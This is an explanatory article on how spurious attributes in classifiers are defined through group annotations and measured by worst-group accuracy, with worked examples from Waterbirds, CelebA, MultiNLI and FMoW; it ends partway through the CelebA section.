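# Group annotations and worst-group accuracy as a working definition of spurious attributes

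## Classifiers, correlations and groups

In machine learning, a spurious attribute is a property of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but that the task's designers think a model should not rely on. The standard example is a water background, which often appears behind waterbirds but does not make a bird a waterbird. To find out whether a model relies on such an attribute, researchers group the test examples by correct answer and attribute, measure the model's accuracy in each group, and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Group annotations record which group each example belongs to.

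The practice developed around a few benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, define a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric for ranking methods. Three datasets recur in the literature. In Waterbirds, a model classifies birds, and the suspect property is the background. In CelebA, it identifies blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the suspect property is gender. In MultiNLI, it decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the suspect property is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence. In much of this work, a method counts as a remedy for spurious correlations if it raises the accuracy of the worst group.

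### Training for the average

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns one label y from a fixed list. To build one, a developer picks a flexible family of functions, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the numbers until the outputs match the labels in a collection of examples called the training data. The developer then measures accuracy on test data, which the algorithm did not use.

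The standard way of adjusting the numbers is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It assigns each training example a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss smallest:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The formula contains inputs and labels but no term for how the model gets from one to the other. Suppose the bird appears against the expected background in 90% of photographs. A rule that uses only the background is then right 90% of the time. A rule that uses the bird's shape, and is right 88% of the time in every group because some birds are small or blurred, has lower average accuracy. Between these two rules, a procedure that minimizes average error picks the background rule, which has zero accuracy on landbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

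A real network can combine both cues, and the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) collects several explanations for why it might rely on the wrong one. The background may be easier to learn than the bird. The bird's features may also be noisier, which makes the background the better predictor in the available data. And a network with enough parameters can memorize the few exceptions, so it can fit the training data without learning what a waterbird looks like.

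The last explanation fits what Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) observed when they introduced Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their standard image network, trained to convergence with ERM, classified almost every training photograph correctly, including the exceptions. On test photographs, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. However, Bell and colleagues cite two later studies in which ERM proved surprisingly robust after enough tuning.

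An ordinary test set does little to expose the problem. Developers commonly shuffle one collection of examples and split it, so the test data contain the same proportion of exceptions as the training data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that shuffling destroys information about how the data change from one source to the next, information needed to tell stable patterns from accidental ones.

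### Labels, attributes and groups

The label y is the answer the classifier should give, which in the bird example is "waterbird" or "landbird". An attribute a is some other property of the input, here the kind of background. A group is the set of all examples that have the same label and the same attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

| | Water background | Land background |
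|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | common in training | rare in training |
| **Landbird** | rare in training | common in training |

The two rare cells are the minority groups, and they are rare because bird type and background are correlated. Waterbirds on land can be rare even when waterbirds and land backgrounds are both common. A classifier that relies on the background does well in the two common cells and fails in the two rare ones, but the rarer those cells are, the less these failures lower its average accuracy.

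Other datasets need larger tables, such as MultiNLI, where three labels and a yes-or-no attribute give six groups. Some benchmarks define groups without using the label. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) includes a test on FMoW, a set of satellite images with 62 classes of land use, where the groups are five regions of the world. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat such cases as variants of one scheme. Grouping by label alone gives the long-standing problem of unbalanced classes, and grouping by a demographic attribute alone gives a familiar fairness criterion, the best possible result for the worst-off group.

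### Three ways of calling a cue spurious

The table shows which combinations are rare, but not why the background, rather than the other attribute, should be the illegitimate one. Researchers have given three main kinds of answer.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, either because two things coincide by chance or because a third thing produces both. For example, a bird's bodily traits determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derive from this idea the requirement that a prediction should stay the same if only the irrelevant property were changed.

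The second concerns stability. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. The link between cow and green is strong but varies, so a model should ignore it and rely on features that predict the label equally well in both countries.

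The third definition refers to a target distribution, the examples on which the model has to work. Yang and colleagues call an attribute's correlation with the label spurious when it holds in the training data but not in the test data. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the choice of test data.

These answers often coincide, but not always. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) offers the second as a substitute for the first, treating whatever holds in both training and test as causal and the rest as spurious. But the phase of the moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tide and brightness is spurious in the statistician's sense, yet stable enough to support decent predictions. The example comes from *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), which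 reviewed how 287 machine-learning papers used the word "spurious". Only 12 used a causal definition. The most common concern, in 126 papers, was whether a correlation generalizes to unseen data; 104 appealed to relevance to the task, and smaller numbers to human-likeness or harm.

### How groups fix the target

Builders of group benchmarks assume that training and test data are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. Waterbirds on land may make up a small fraction of the training set and half of a test set, but the photographs in that group come from the same distribution in both. Sagawa and colleagues treated every mixture of the groups as a possible test distribution. Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's lowest accuracy over all these mixtures.

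The effect of changing the mixture is easy to calculate. Yang and colleagues split the input into core features, which belong to the label (bill, feet, plumage), and the attribute. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a label as a product of three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

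The first factor is the evidence from the bird, the second is what the background adds, and the third is how common the label is to begin with. In an invented training set of 1,000 photographs, half show waterbirds, and nine in ten birds of each kind appear on the expected background. One photograph shows water and a bird too blurred for its shape to help, so the first factor is 1. The second is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, since 90% of waterbirds and 50% of all birds have water behind them. The third is 0.5. The product, 0.9, is the probability that the bird is a waterbird. If the four groups are mixed in equal shares instead, half of the waterbirds and half of all birds have water behind them, so the second factor falls to 1 and the product to 0.5. The background then no longer helps predict the label, although the photographs themselves are the same.

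If the bird had been plainly visible, so that its shape determined the label, the second factor would have been 1 in both mixtures. The background helps predict the label only when the core features leave some doubt or the model has failed to learn them.

Whoever defines the groups therefore decides which changes in distribution count. If the groups are defined by bird type and background, the possible target distributions are all the mixtures of those four groups and no others. Suppose that every waterbird photograph, in training and test alike, carried a photographer's signature and no landbird photograph did. A model that relied on the signature would score perfectly in all four groups. Group benchmarks do at least specify their target distributions. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely specify the distributions to which a model should generalize.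 They add that no model can generalize to all distributions, since every correlation fails in some distribution.

### A "non-predictive" attribute that predicts

The dependence on a target matters for reading the most explicit definition in the survey literature, which appears in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In this definition, each training example has a label and a spurious attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation is the association between the two, and the groups are the combinations of label and attribute.

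Taken literally, this cannot be right. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, the background alone gives the correct label for 900. If it did not predict the label in training, nothing in ERM would lead a model to use it. Ye and colleagues also explain that models trained with ERM tend to rely on the attribute when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn.

The first of two ways to rescue the definition is to take "non-predictive" to mean that the attribute does not determine the label. The survey supports this reading by noting that one attribute value can occur with several labels, as water occurs behind both kinds of bird. But the reading conflicts with *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which argues that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious, and that its strength should not decide whether it is spurious. If a training set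 showed every waterbird over water and every landbird over land, two of the four groups would be empty and the background would always match the label, but it would be no more legitimate as a cue.

The other way is to read "non-predictive" as a statement about the target distribution. In the evenly mixed set of photographs, the background does not predict the type of bird. This reading seems better because it makes the definition true of Waterbirds and consistent with Yang and colleagues. It also leaves the definition incomplete until someone chooses the target distribution, and in a group benchmark, choosing the groups also sets that target.

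### The procedure in four steps

In practice, then, "the model relies on a spurious attribute" has come to mean the outcome of a short procedure:

1. Name an attribute. Someone decides that the background, and not the photographer's signature or the time of day, is the property on which the classifier should not rely.
2. Label it. Every example that enters the score needs a value of a. The builders of Waterbirds know the background because they put it there; for MultiNLI they check for the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing".
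3. Cross it with y. Each pair of a label value and an attribute value becomes a group.
4. Score the worst group. The accuracy in each group is computed separately, and the lowest one is the result.

Crossing labels with an attribute to form groups and scoring a classifier on each group are mechanical steps, but calling the attribute spurious requires judgment. Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to decide whether a dependence is spurious for a particular use. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which includes an audit of features for signs of spuriousness, likewise treats the term as "not a purely statistical predicate".

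Researchers still use this procedure. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group and average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses the same four groups for Waterbirds and CelebA and six for MultiNLI. Researchers have also applied the procedure to models that were never trained on the benchmark. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* uses the Waterbirds groups to evaluate vision-language models, which match images to written descriptions and can classify birds without any examples of the task. The correlation in the Waterbirds training set doesn't affect such a model, since anything it has learned about waterbirds and water came from other data, but the evaluation still uses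 the same four groups and reports the lowest accuracy among them.

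## What worst-group accuracy measures and guarantees

Ye and colleagues write the worst-group accuracy of a classifier f as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wg}}(f) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

where Acc_g(f) is the share of test examples in group g that f labels correctly. The minimum is more than a cautious convention. Sagawa and colleagues derived it from distributionally robust optimization, which looks for the model with the best worst case over a whole set of possible distributions. Their derivation also makes clear what the number guarantees.

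### From mixtures of groups to one group

Let P_g be the distribution of inputs and labels inside group g. The training distribution is then a mixture in which each group has some share α_g:

$$P = \sum_{g=1}^{m} \alpha_g P_g$$

In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land is 56 of 4,795 photographs, or 1.2%. The uncertainty set, the collection of possible test distributions, contains every mixture of the same groups in some shares q_g:

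$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \geq 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

With four groups, the possible shares form a tetrahedron, and each corner is a distribution that contains only one group. For any number of groups, the shape is called a simplex.

A classifier's accuracy on any mixture is the average of its group accuracies, weighted by the shares. This is a linear function of the shares, so moving one percent of the examples from a better group to a worse one always costs the same amount of accuracy. Starting from any mixture, we can keep moving examples into the worst group until nothing else is left, and accuracy never rises on the way. The lowest point therefore lies at a corner:

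$$\sum_{g} q_g\, \text{Acc}_g(f) \;\geq\; \min_g \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

Sagawa and colleagues state the argument in terms of loss, where the worst case is the maximum. Accuracy is the special case in which a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0.

Earlier work often defined the uncertainty set as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, but a large set of that kind can produce models fitted to implausible cases. A set made up of mixtures of groups allows very large shifts in a few directions that someone has reason to expect.

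A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 86% is right at least 86% of the time on any mixture of the same groups, provided that the distribution of examples within each group doesn't change. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, next year's waterbirds on land are photographed with a different camera. It also applies only to true accuracies, which test sets estimate. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, also assume that the distribution within each group stays the same, and acknowledge that this becomes more plausible as the attribute covers more of the ways in which inputs vary.

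Accuracy on a mixture of groups can be well above worst-group accuracy. Sun and colleagues report that an ERM network tuned for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds correctly classified 99.0% of landbirds on land, 86.6% of landbirds on water, 86.0% of waterbirds on land and 95.8% of waterbirds on water. Weighting these accuracies by each group's share of the training set gives 97.6%. The same network would score 92.3% on the mixture in the Waterbirds test set and 91.8% on four equal groups. Its accuracy would fall to 86.0% only on a test set made up entirely of waterbirds on land.

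### A rule that reads only the background

On the Waterbirds training set, a rule that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water gives the following result.

| Group | Training photographs | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | all correct |
| Landbird on water | 184 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | all wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | all correct |

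The rule, which ignores the bird, is right on 4,555 of 4,795 photographs, so its average accuracy is 95.0%, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average accuracy of 97.3%, only 2.3 points higher.

The 95.0% depends on the mix of groups in the training set. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the rule would be right on exactly half of it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set when they report an average. Other researchers report plain test accuracy, and published averages for similar models can differ by several points because of this choice alone.

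### The partition decides what counts

The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% because each group combines a bird type with a background. We can regroup the same 4,795 photographs without changing the rule.

| How groups are formed | Accuracy in each group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Bird type and background | 100%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 0% |
| Background alone | land 98.4%, water 85.2% | 85.2% |
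| Bird type alone | landbirds 95.0%, waterbirds 95.0% | 95.0% |

A classifier that relies only on the background has excellent worst-group accuracy when the groups are defined by bird type alone, and respectable worst-group accuracy when they are defined by background alone. This happens because the accuracy of a merged group is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts, so merging groups can never lower the minimum. Splitting groups can never raise it, and if every photograph were its own group, any classifier that made a single mistake would score zero.

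Scores from different partitions are therefore not comparable, even on the same data. In CivilComments, a classifier sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions an identity such as "female" or "Muslim". One version merges eight identity categories into one yes-or-no attribute, and another keeps them separate. Sun and colleagues reused an earlier study's code and got very different worst-group scores, which they traced to the earlier study's use of the finer groups in evaluation. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, left other researchers' CivilComments scores out of a comparison for the same reason.

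The satellite-image benchmark FMoW groups images by the attribute alone, in this case region. *WILDS* (2020), which defines the version in common use, scores a model by its accuracy in the worst of the five regions. Africa and Oceania have far less data than the other regions. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the worst region was generally Africa. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) still reports worst-region accuracy and, like the WILDS evaluation code, drops images whose region is recorded as "Other".

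A low worst-group accuracy on FMoW means that the model performs poorly in at least one region, but not necessarily that it uses region as a shortcut to the label. Conversely, a classifier could use soil color to guess the most common land use in each region and still do tolerably everywhere, much as the background-only rule reached 85.2%. The accuracy floor is also narrower, since it covers changes in the shares of the regions but not in the mix of land uses within a region. Crossing the 62 labels with the five regions would close that gap but create 310 groups. Conditions within each region may also have changed between the training images, which date from 2002 to 2013, and the test images, which date from 2016 to 2018.

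### Worst case, balanced case and known case

Worst-group accuracy is one of several ways to summarize a list of group accuracies. Another is their plain average, which equals accuracy on a test set with equally large groups and which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy. A classifier with 95% accuracy in three groups and 55% in the fourth has a higher average than one with 80% in all four (85% versus 80%), but a lower worst-group accuracy (55% versus 80%).

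In practice the two measures often agree, and Yang and colleagues found them linearly related across the models they trained. But training for one does not always improve the other. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM with sampling every group equally often and with group DRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss. Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% for ERM, 64.8% for equal sampling and 77.7% for group DRO. Equal sampling overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

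Other weights would not necessarily have helped. When the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (and some technical conditions hold), there are always weights under which minimizing the weighted average loss also minimizes the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for the non-convex case, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose a model has three possible settings and two data points. The first setting has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, the second has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-case loss. But for any weights, either the first or the second setting has a weighted average loss of at most 0.5, which is below the third's 0.6, so minimizing the weighted average never selects the third.

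If we know the group proportions a classifier will face, optimizing for the worst group can lower overall accuracy unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues start from a classifier trained as if all groups were equally common, then adjust it to the test set's group proportions, which they estimate from unlabeled test images. On CelebA, this adjustment deliberately lets the classifier use gender as a clue to hair color again. Accuracy on blond men fell from 84.7% to 51.3%, but overall accuracy, weighted by test group size, rose from about 93.2% to 95.5%.

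The same figures show low precision, the fraction of a model's positive answers that are correct, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. The test set has 180 blond men and 7,535 men who are not blond. Before the adjustment, the classifier labeled about 152 of the blond men correctly and wrongly called about 394 of the others blond, so only 28% of the men it called blond were blond. After the adjustment, about 50% were. Accuracy within a group that shares one label is a form of recall, the fraction of true cases that the model finds, and precision can move in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which they consider alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis. Whether 28% precision is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for, which worst-group accuracy does not take into account.

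### What a low score leaves open

Ye and colleagues write that worst-group accuracy will be high if a model does not exploit spurious attributes. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) calls a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy a "strong indicator" of reliance on them. Both are reasonable rules of thumb, but neither holds in general. A classifier that labels every photograph "landbird" ignores the background and everything else in the photograph, yet it has an average accuracy of 76.8% on the Waterbirds training mixture and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

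A less extreme pair of invented classifiers shows the difficulty better. Suppose that the four test groups are equally large.

| Group | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95% | 95% |
| Landbird on water | 65% | 95% |
| Waterbird on land | 60% | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 90% | 60% |
| **Average** | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| **Worst group** | 60% | 60% |

The two classifiers have the same average accuracy, the same worst-group accuracy and the same worst group, though in B another group ties with it. Classifier A is 30 points less accurate when a bird appears on the unexpected background. Classifier B is equally accurate on both backgrounds, so training it to ignore the background would not help. It is less accurate on waterbirds, perhaps because photographers photographed many of them from far away.

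The accuracy gap between groups with the same label helps distinguish a spurious correlation from other causes of low worst-group accuracy. Sun and colleagues point out that if accuracy is equal across attribute values for each label, the worst group cannot be the worst because of a spurious correlation. In their MultiNLI results, an ERM model scored 68.6% on its worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, and 82.0% on neutral pairs without one. A second model, trained on a subsample with equally many examples from each group, scored 68.4% and 69.8% on the same two groups. The worst-group scores are nearly identical, but the gap shrank from 13.4 points to 1.4. The second model was worse than the first in five of the six groups, most likely because it had few training examples. The smallest group has 1,521, so a balanced subsample can hold at most 9,126 of the 206,175 training examples.

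An accuracy gap between groups with the same label still does not prove that the model relies on the attribute. The smaller group may have too few training examples for the model to generalize. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO models for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The smaller group may also be inherently harder to classify. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) uses simulated data in which groups differ only in label and attribute, because real groups can differ in other ways, such as the amount of label noise.

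Wrong labels distort measured accuracy especially in small groups. Suppose annotators had mistakenly marked 1% of the non-blond men in the CelebA test set as blond. About 75 of the 180 photographs labeled as blond men would then be wrong, and a classifier that judged hair color perfectly would score about 58% on that group. The 1% is hypothetical, but LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain incorrect labels, which they kept so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

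Ignoring the spurious attribute can even cause a model to have low accuracy on some group. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) compares a model that uses only core features with one that also uses a spurious feature. When the core features are noisy or not expressive enough, the core-only model is less accurate, and the loss can differ widely between groups.

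The cause matters because it determines the remedy. Yang and colleagues separate spurious correlation from attribute imbalance (some attribute values are rare), class imbalance (some labels are rare) and attribute generalization (some values never occur in training). They found that retraining only a network's final classifier on balanced data helped substantially on datasets dominated by spurious correlation or class imbalance, but not at all on those dominated by attribute imbalance. They classify MultiNLI as dominated by attribute imbalance, although 76% of its training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. Their measure of correlation is low for MultiNLI, presumably because only 7% of pairs contain such a word. Bell and colleagues instead use a Bayes factor called K to estimate how much harder the correlation makes the task.

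High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. If a classifier's worst-group accuracy is 95%, then changing the background can lower its accuracy by at most five points for either kind of bird, whatever the network does internally.

### A spurious term and a core term

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula that separates reliance on the attribute from weak use of the core features. They work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input and its last layer uses to classify it. They average the embeddings within each group. The spurious direction, Δ_spur, is the difference between the means of two backgrounds with the same bird type, and the core direction, Δ_core, is the difference between the means of two bird types on the same background.

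The last layer has a weight vector β. Let s be the distance by which a change of background shifts its output, measured in standard deviations of that output, and let c be the corresponding distance for a change of bird type. In the ordinary case where s is positive, the theorem becomes

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - c}{2}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}, \quad c = \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}$$

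where E_worst is the error rate of the worst group, Σ is the covariance of the embeddings and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The formula has a simple geometry. A typical minority example lies (c − s)/2 standard deviations on the correct side of the decision boundary, because its background pulls it toward the wrong answer. A typical majority example lies (c + s)/2 on the correct side.

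The worst-group error depends only on the difference between s and c. A classifier with s = 1 and c = 3 has an error of Φ(−1), or 15.9%, on its worst groups, and so does a classifier with s = 0 and c = 2, which doesn't respond to the background at all. On the majority groups, the first classifier's error is 2.3% and the second's is 15.9%. Even in this idealized setting, then, worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to determine how much a model relies on the attribute.

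The proof needs strong assumptions. Embeddings in every group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the background shifts both kinds of bird equally, and the minority groups are almost absent from the training data. The theorem can split the error between two causes only because these assumptions rule out others, such as a noisier group, mislabeled examples and sampling error. Park and colleagues argue that the same structure holds in real networks. In their experiments, worst-group accuracy fell as the spurious term grew and rose with the core term, which supports the direction of both effects but not the exact formula.

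### Sampling error and the bias of a minimum

Worst-group accuracy usually rests on the smallest group in the test set, which makes it a noisy number. If a classifier's true accuracy in a group is p and the test set has n examples of that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% for ERM on CelebA. The worst group, blond men, has only 180 photographs in the test set, so the standard error is 3.7 points and an approximate 95% interval runs from 40% to 55%. Each photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a point. The same model's average accuracy, 94.9%, was measured on 19,962 photographs and has a standard error of 0.2 points.

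The gap between 47.8% and group DRO's 88.9% is far too large to be noise, but smaller gaps are less certain. On CelebA, upweighting the rare groups gave 83.3%, 5.6 points below group DRO. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.8 and 2.3 points. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 3.6 points, so it could easily be chance.

The formula accounts only for random variation in which photographs ended up in the test set. Accuracy also varies between training runs, because networks start from different random states and see the data in a different order. LaBonte and colleagues trained a class-balanced version of ERM three times and found a standard deviation of 5.6 points in worst-group accuracy on CelebA, using the same test photographs each time.

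Taking a minimum also introduces a bias. Suppose that a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in each of four groups, and that each group has 180 test examples. The standard error is then about 3 points per group, so some measured accuracies will fall above 80% and others below. The minimum always picks the lowest. On average it will be about 77%, although no group has a true accuracy below 80%. In general, the expected value of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected values:

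$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \widehat{\text{Acc}}_g\big] \;\leq\; \min_g \mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\text{Acc}}_g\big]$$

In Sun and colleagues' results for the balanced-subsample model on MultiNLI, the worst group probably changed from run to run. They report a worst-group accuracy of 67.9% averaged over four runs. When each group's accuracy is averaged over those runs first, the lowest is 68.4%. A change in the worst group would explain why the first figure is lower.

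The bias is largest when the groups have similar true accuracies. If one group is far below the rest, the minimum nearly always selects that group and the bias almost vanishes. The score therefore underestimates worst-group accuracy slightly more for a method that has equalized its groups than for one with an obvious failure. When the differences between groups are very small, it is doubtful whether the minimum identifies a stable worst group. Bell and colleagues say that such a benchmark has no real "worst group", and reject ImageNetBG, which tests classifiers on altered backgrounds, because ERM's accuracy barely varies between its groups.

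More groups make the bias worse. With 400 groups of 180 examples, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the expected minimum would be about 71%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) built image datasets with 400 groups by redrawing 20 classes of subject in 20 visual styles. For choosing among models, it proposes top-M worst-group accuracy, which considers the M weakest groups instead of only the weakest. In its most diverse setting, selecting by the three weakest groups gave a better final worst-group accuracy than selecting by the weakest one on five of six datasets. The score rose from 84.2% to 94.2% on the bird images and fell by half a point on the dog images.

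## Waterbirds and CelebA: a correlation built in and a correlation found

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two labels, two attribute values and four groups, and researchers usually report results on them together, as *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still does. Sagawa and colleagues created the correlation between bird type and background in Waterbirds by choosing a background for each bird. In CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity photographs, hair color and gender were already correlated.

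### Making Waterbirds

The birds come from CUB, a set of bird photographs labeled by species, with a mask marking each bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues labeled as waterbirds all seabirds, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, puffins and terns, and a group they called waterfowl, which includes mallards, grebes, mergansers and the Pacific loon. They labeled every other species a landbird. They then cut out each bird using its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a large set of images sorted by type of scene. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. "Land" in this benchmark therefore means forest, and a high score doesn't show how well a model classifies birds on beaches or in fields.

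In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The test set uses the birds from CUB's official test set, and the validation set uses a random fifth of the birds from CUB's official training set. In both, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
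| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| **Total** | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

(The counts are those of LaBonte and colleagues, except that they print 2,225 for the two landbird groups in the test set, which doesn't fit the total.)

The balance gives researchers enough examples of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. With the training proportions, the test set would have about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. If a classifier's accuracy in that group is 86%, the standard error is 1.4 points with 642 photographs and 4.3 points with 64. The validation set would have about 13 such photographs, so one photograph would change the group's accuracy by nearly eight points, and hyperparameters chosen by that score would mostly reflect noise.

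The price is that accuracy on the test set no longer estimates accuracy on data like the training data, which is why Sagawa and colleagues reweight their average to the training proportions:

$$\text{Avg} = 0.730\,A_{\text{landbird, land}} + 0.038\,A_{\text{landbird, water}} + 0.012\,A_{\text{waterbird, land}} + 0.220\,A_{\text{waterbird, water}}$$

A classifier that misclassifies every waterbird on land loses only 1.2 points on this weighted average. The weighting makes sense only when the training and test sets contain the same groups. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, dropped the weighting because some of their training sets lack groups that appear in the test set.

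### What the construction buys and costs

Because the builders chose each background by label, the waterbirds on land should resemble the waterbirds on water in everything except the background. When a classifier does worse on waterbirds on land, the researcher knows where the correlation came from and can change it. Sagawa and colleagues published the script, so anyone can rebuild the dataset with other backgrounds or group sizes.

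Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 Waterbirds training photographs that run against the correlation, which make up 5% of the training set. Without them, the worst-group accuracy of ERM fell from 74.9% to 33.4%, and that of group DRO from 82.2% to 27.6%. Group DRO can only give more weight to groups that contain examples, so it cannot make up for the missing ones. Their own method lost little accuracy, reaching about 92%. It trains a small network to find the bird, fills in the hole the bird leaves, and pastes birds onto backgrounds drawn from the whole training set. The network needed only 287 hand-marked images, which took one annotator a little over four hours. The result is impressive, but the method repeats, with random pairings, the cutting and pasting used to build Waterbirds, and Roder and Schweighofer say that it does not address cues belonging to the object itself.

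Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds validation set so that the comparison between methods would not depend on unstable hyperparameters, though they point out that validation data held out from someone's own dataset would be as skewed as the training data. But many later methods train on the validation set as well as tune on it. LaBonte and colleagues retrained a network's last layer on half of the validation set. One version sampled equally from every group, and the other sampled equally from both labels without using group annotations. The group-balanced and label-balanced versions reached 92.4% and 92.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but 87.0% and 73.7% on CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird is already split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the labels also balances the groups. The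 label-balanced version therefore still benefits from the group information used to build that set.

Pasting an object onto a new background changes more than the background. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cropped objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and pasted them at several sizes onto backgrounds from which software had erased the original object. A standard network, ResNet-50, correctly classified 76.1% of the ordinary photographs. The table gives its accuracy on the pasted images with the object in the center.

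| Share of the image the object fills | Its own background | Another image's background |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| One sixteenth | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Even on its own background, a pasted object is harder to recognize than an untouched one, and the harm from a foreign background grows from 19 points to 30 as the object shrinks. Fatima and colleagues pasted rectangular crops, which look cruder than the outlined birds of Waterbirds, so the effects may differ in magnitude there, but a foreign background probably still does more harm when the bird is smaller. The 95% in Waterbirds sets how often the background agrees with the label, but how much a classifier relies on the background also depends on how much of each picture the bird fills.

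### CelebA's four groups

For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues used the existing annotation "Blond_Hair" as the label and "Male" as the attribute, and kept the dataset's official split. Taken at face value, the two annotations give the following groups.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
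| Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| **Total** | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

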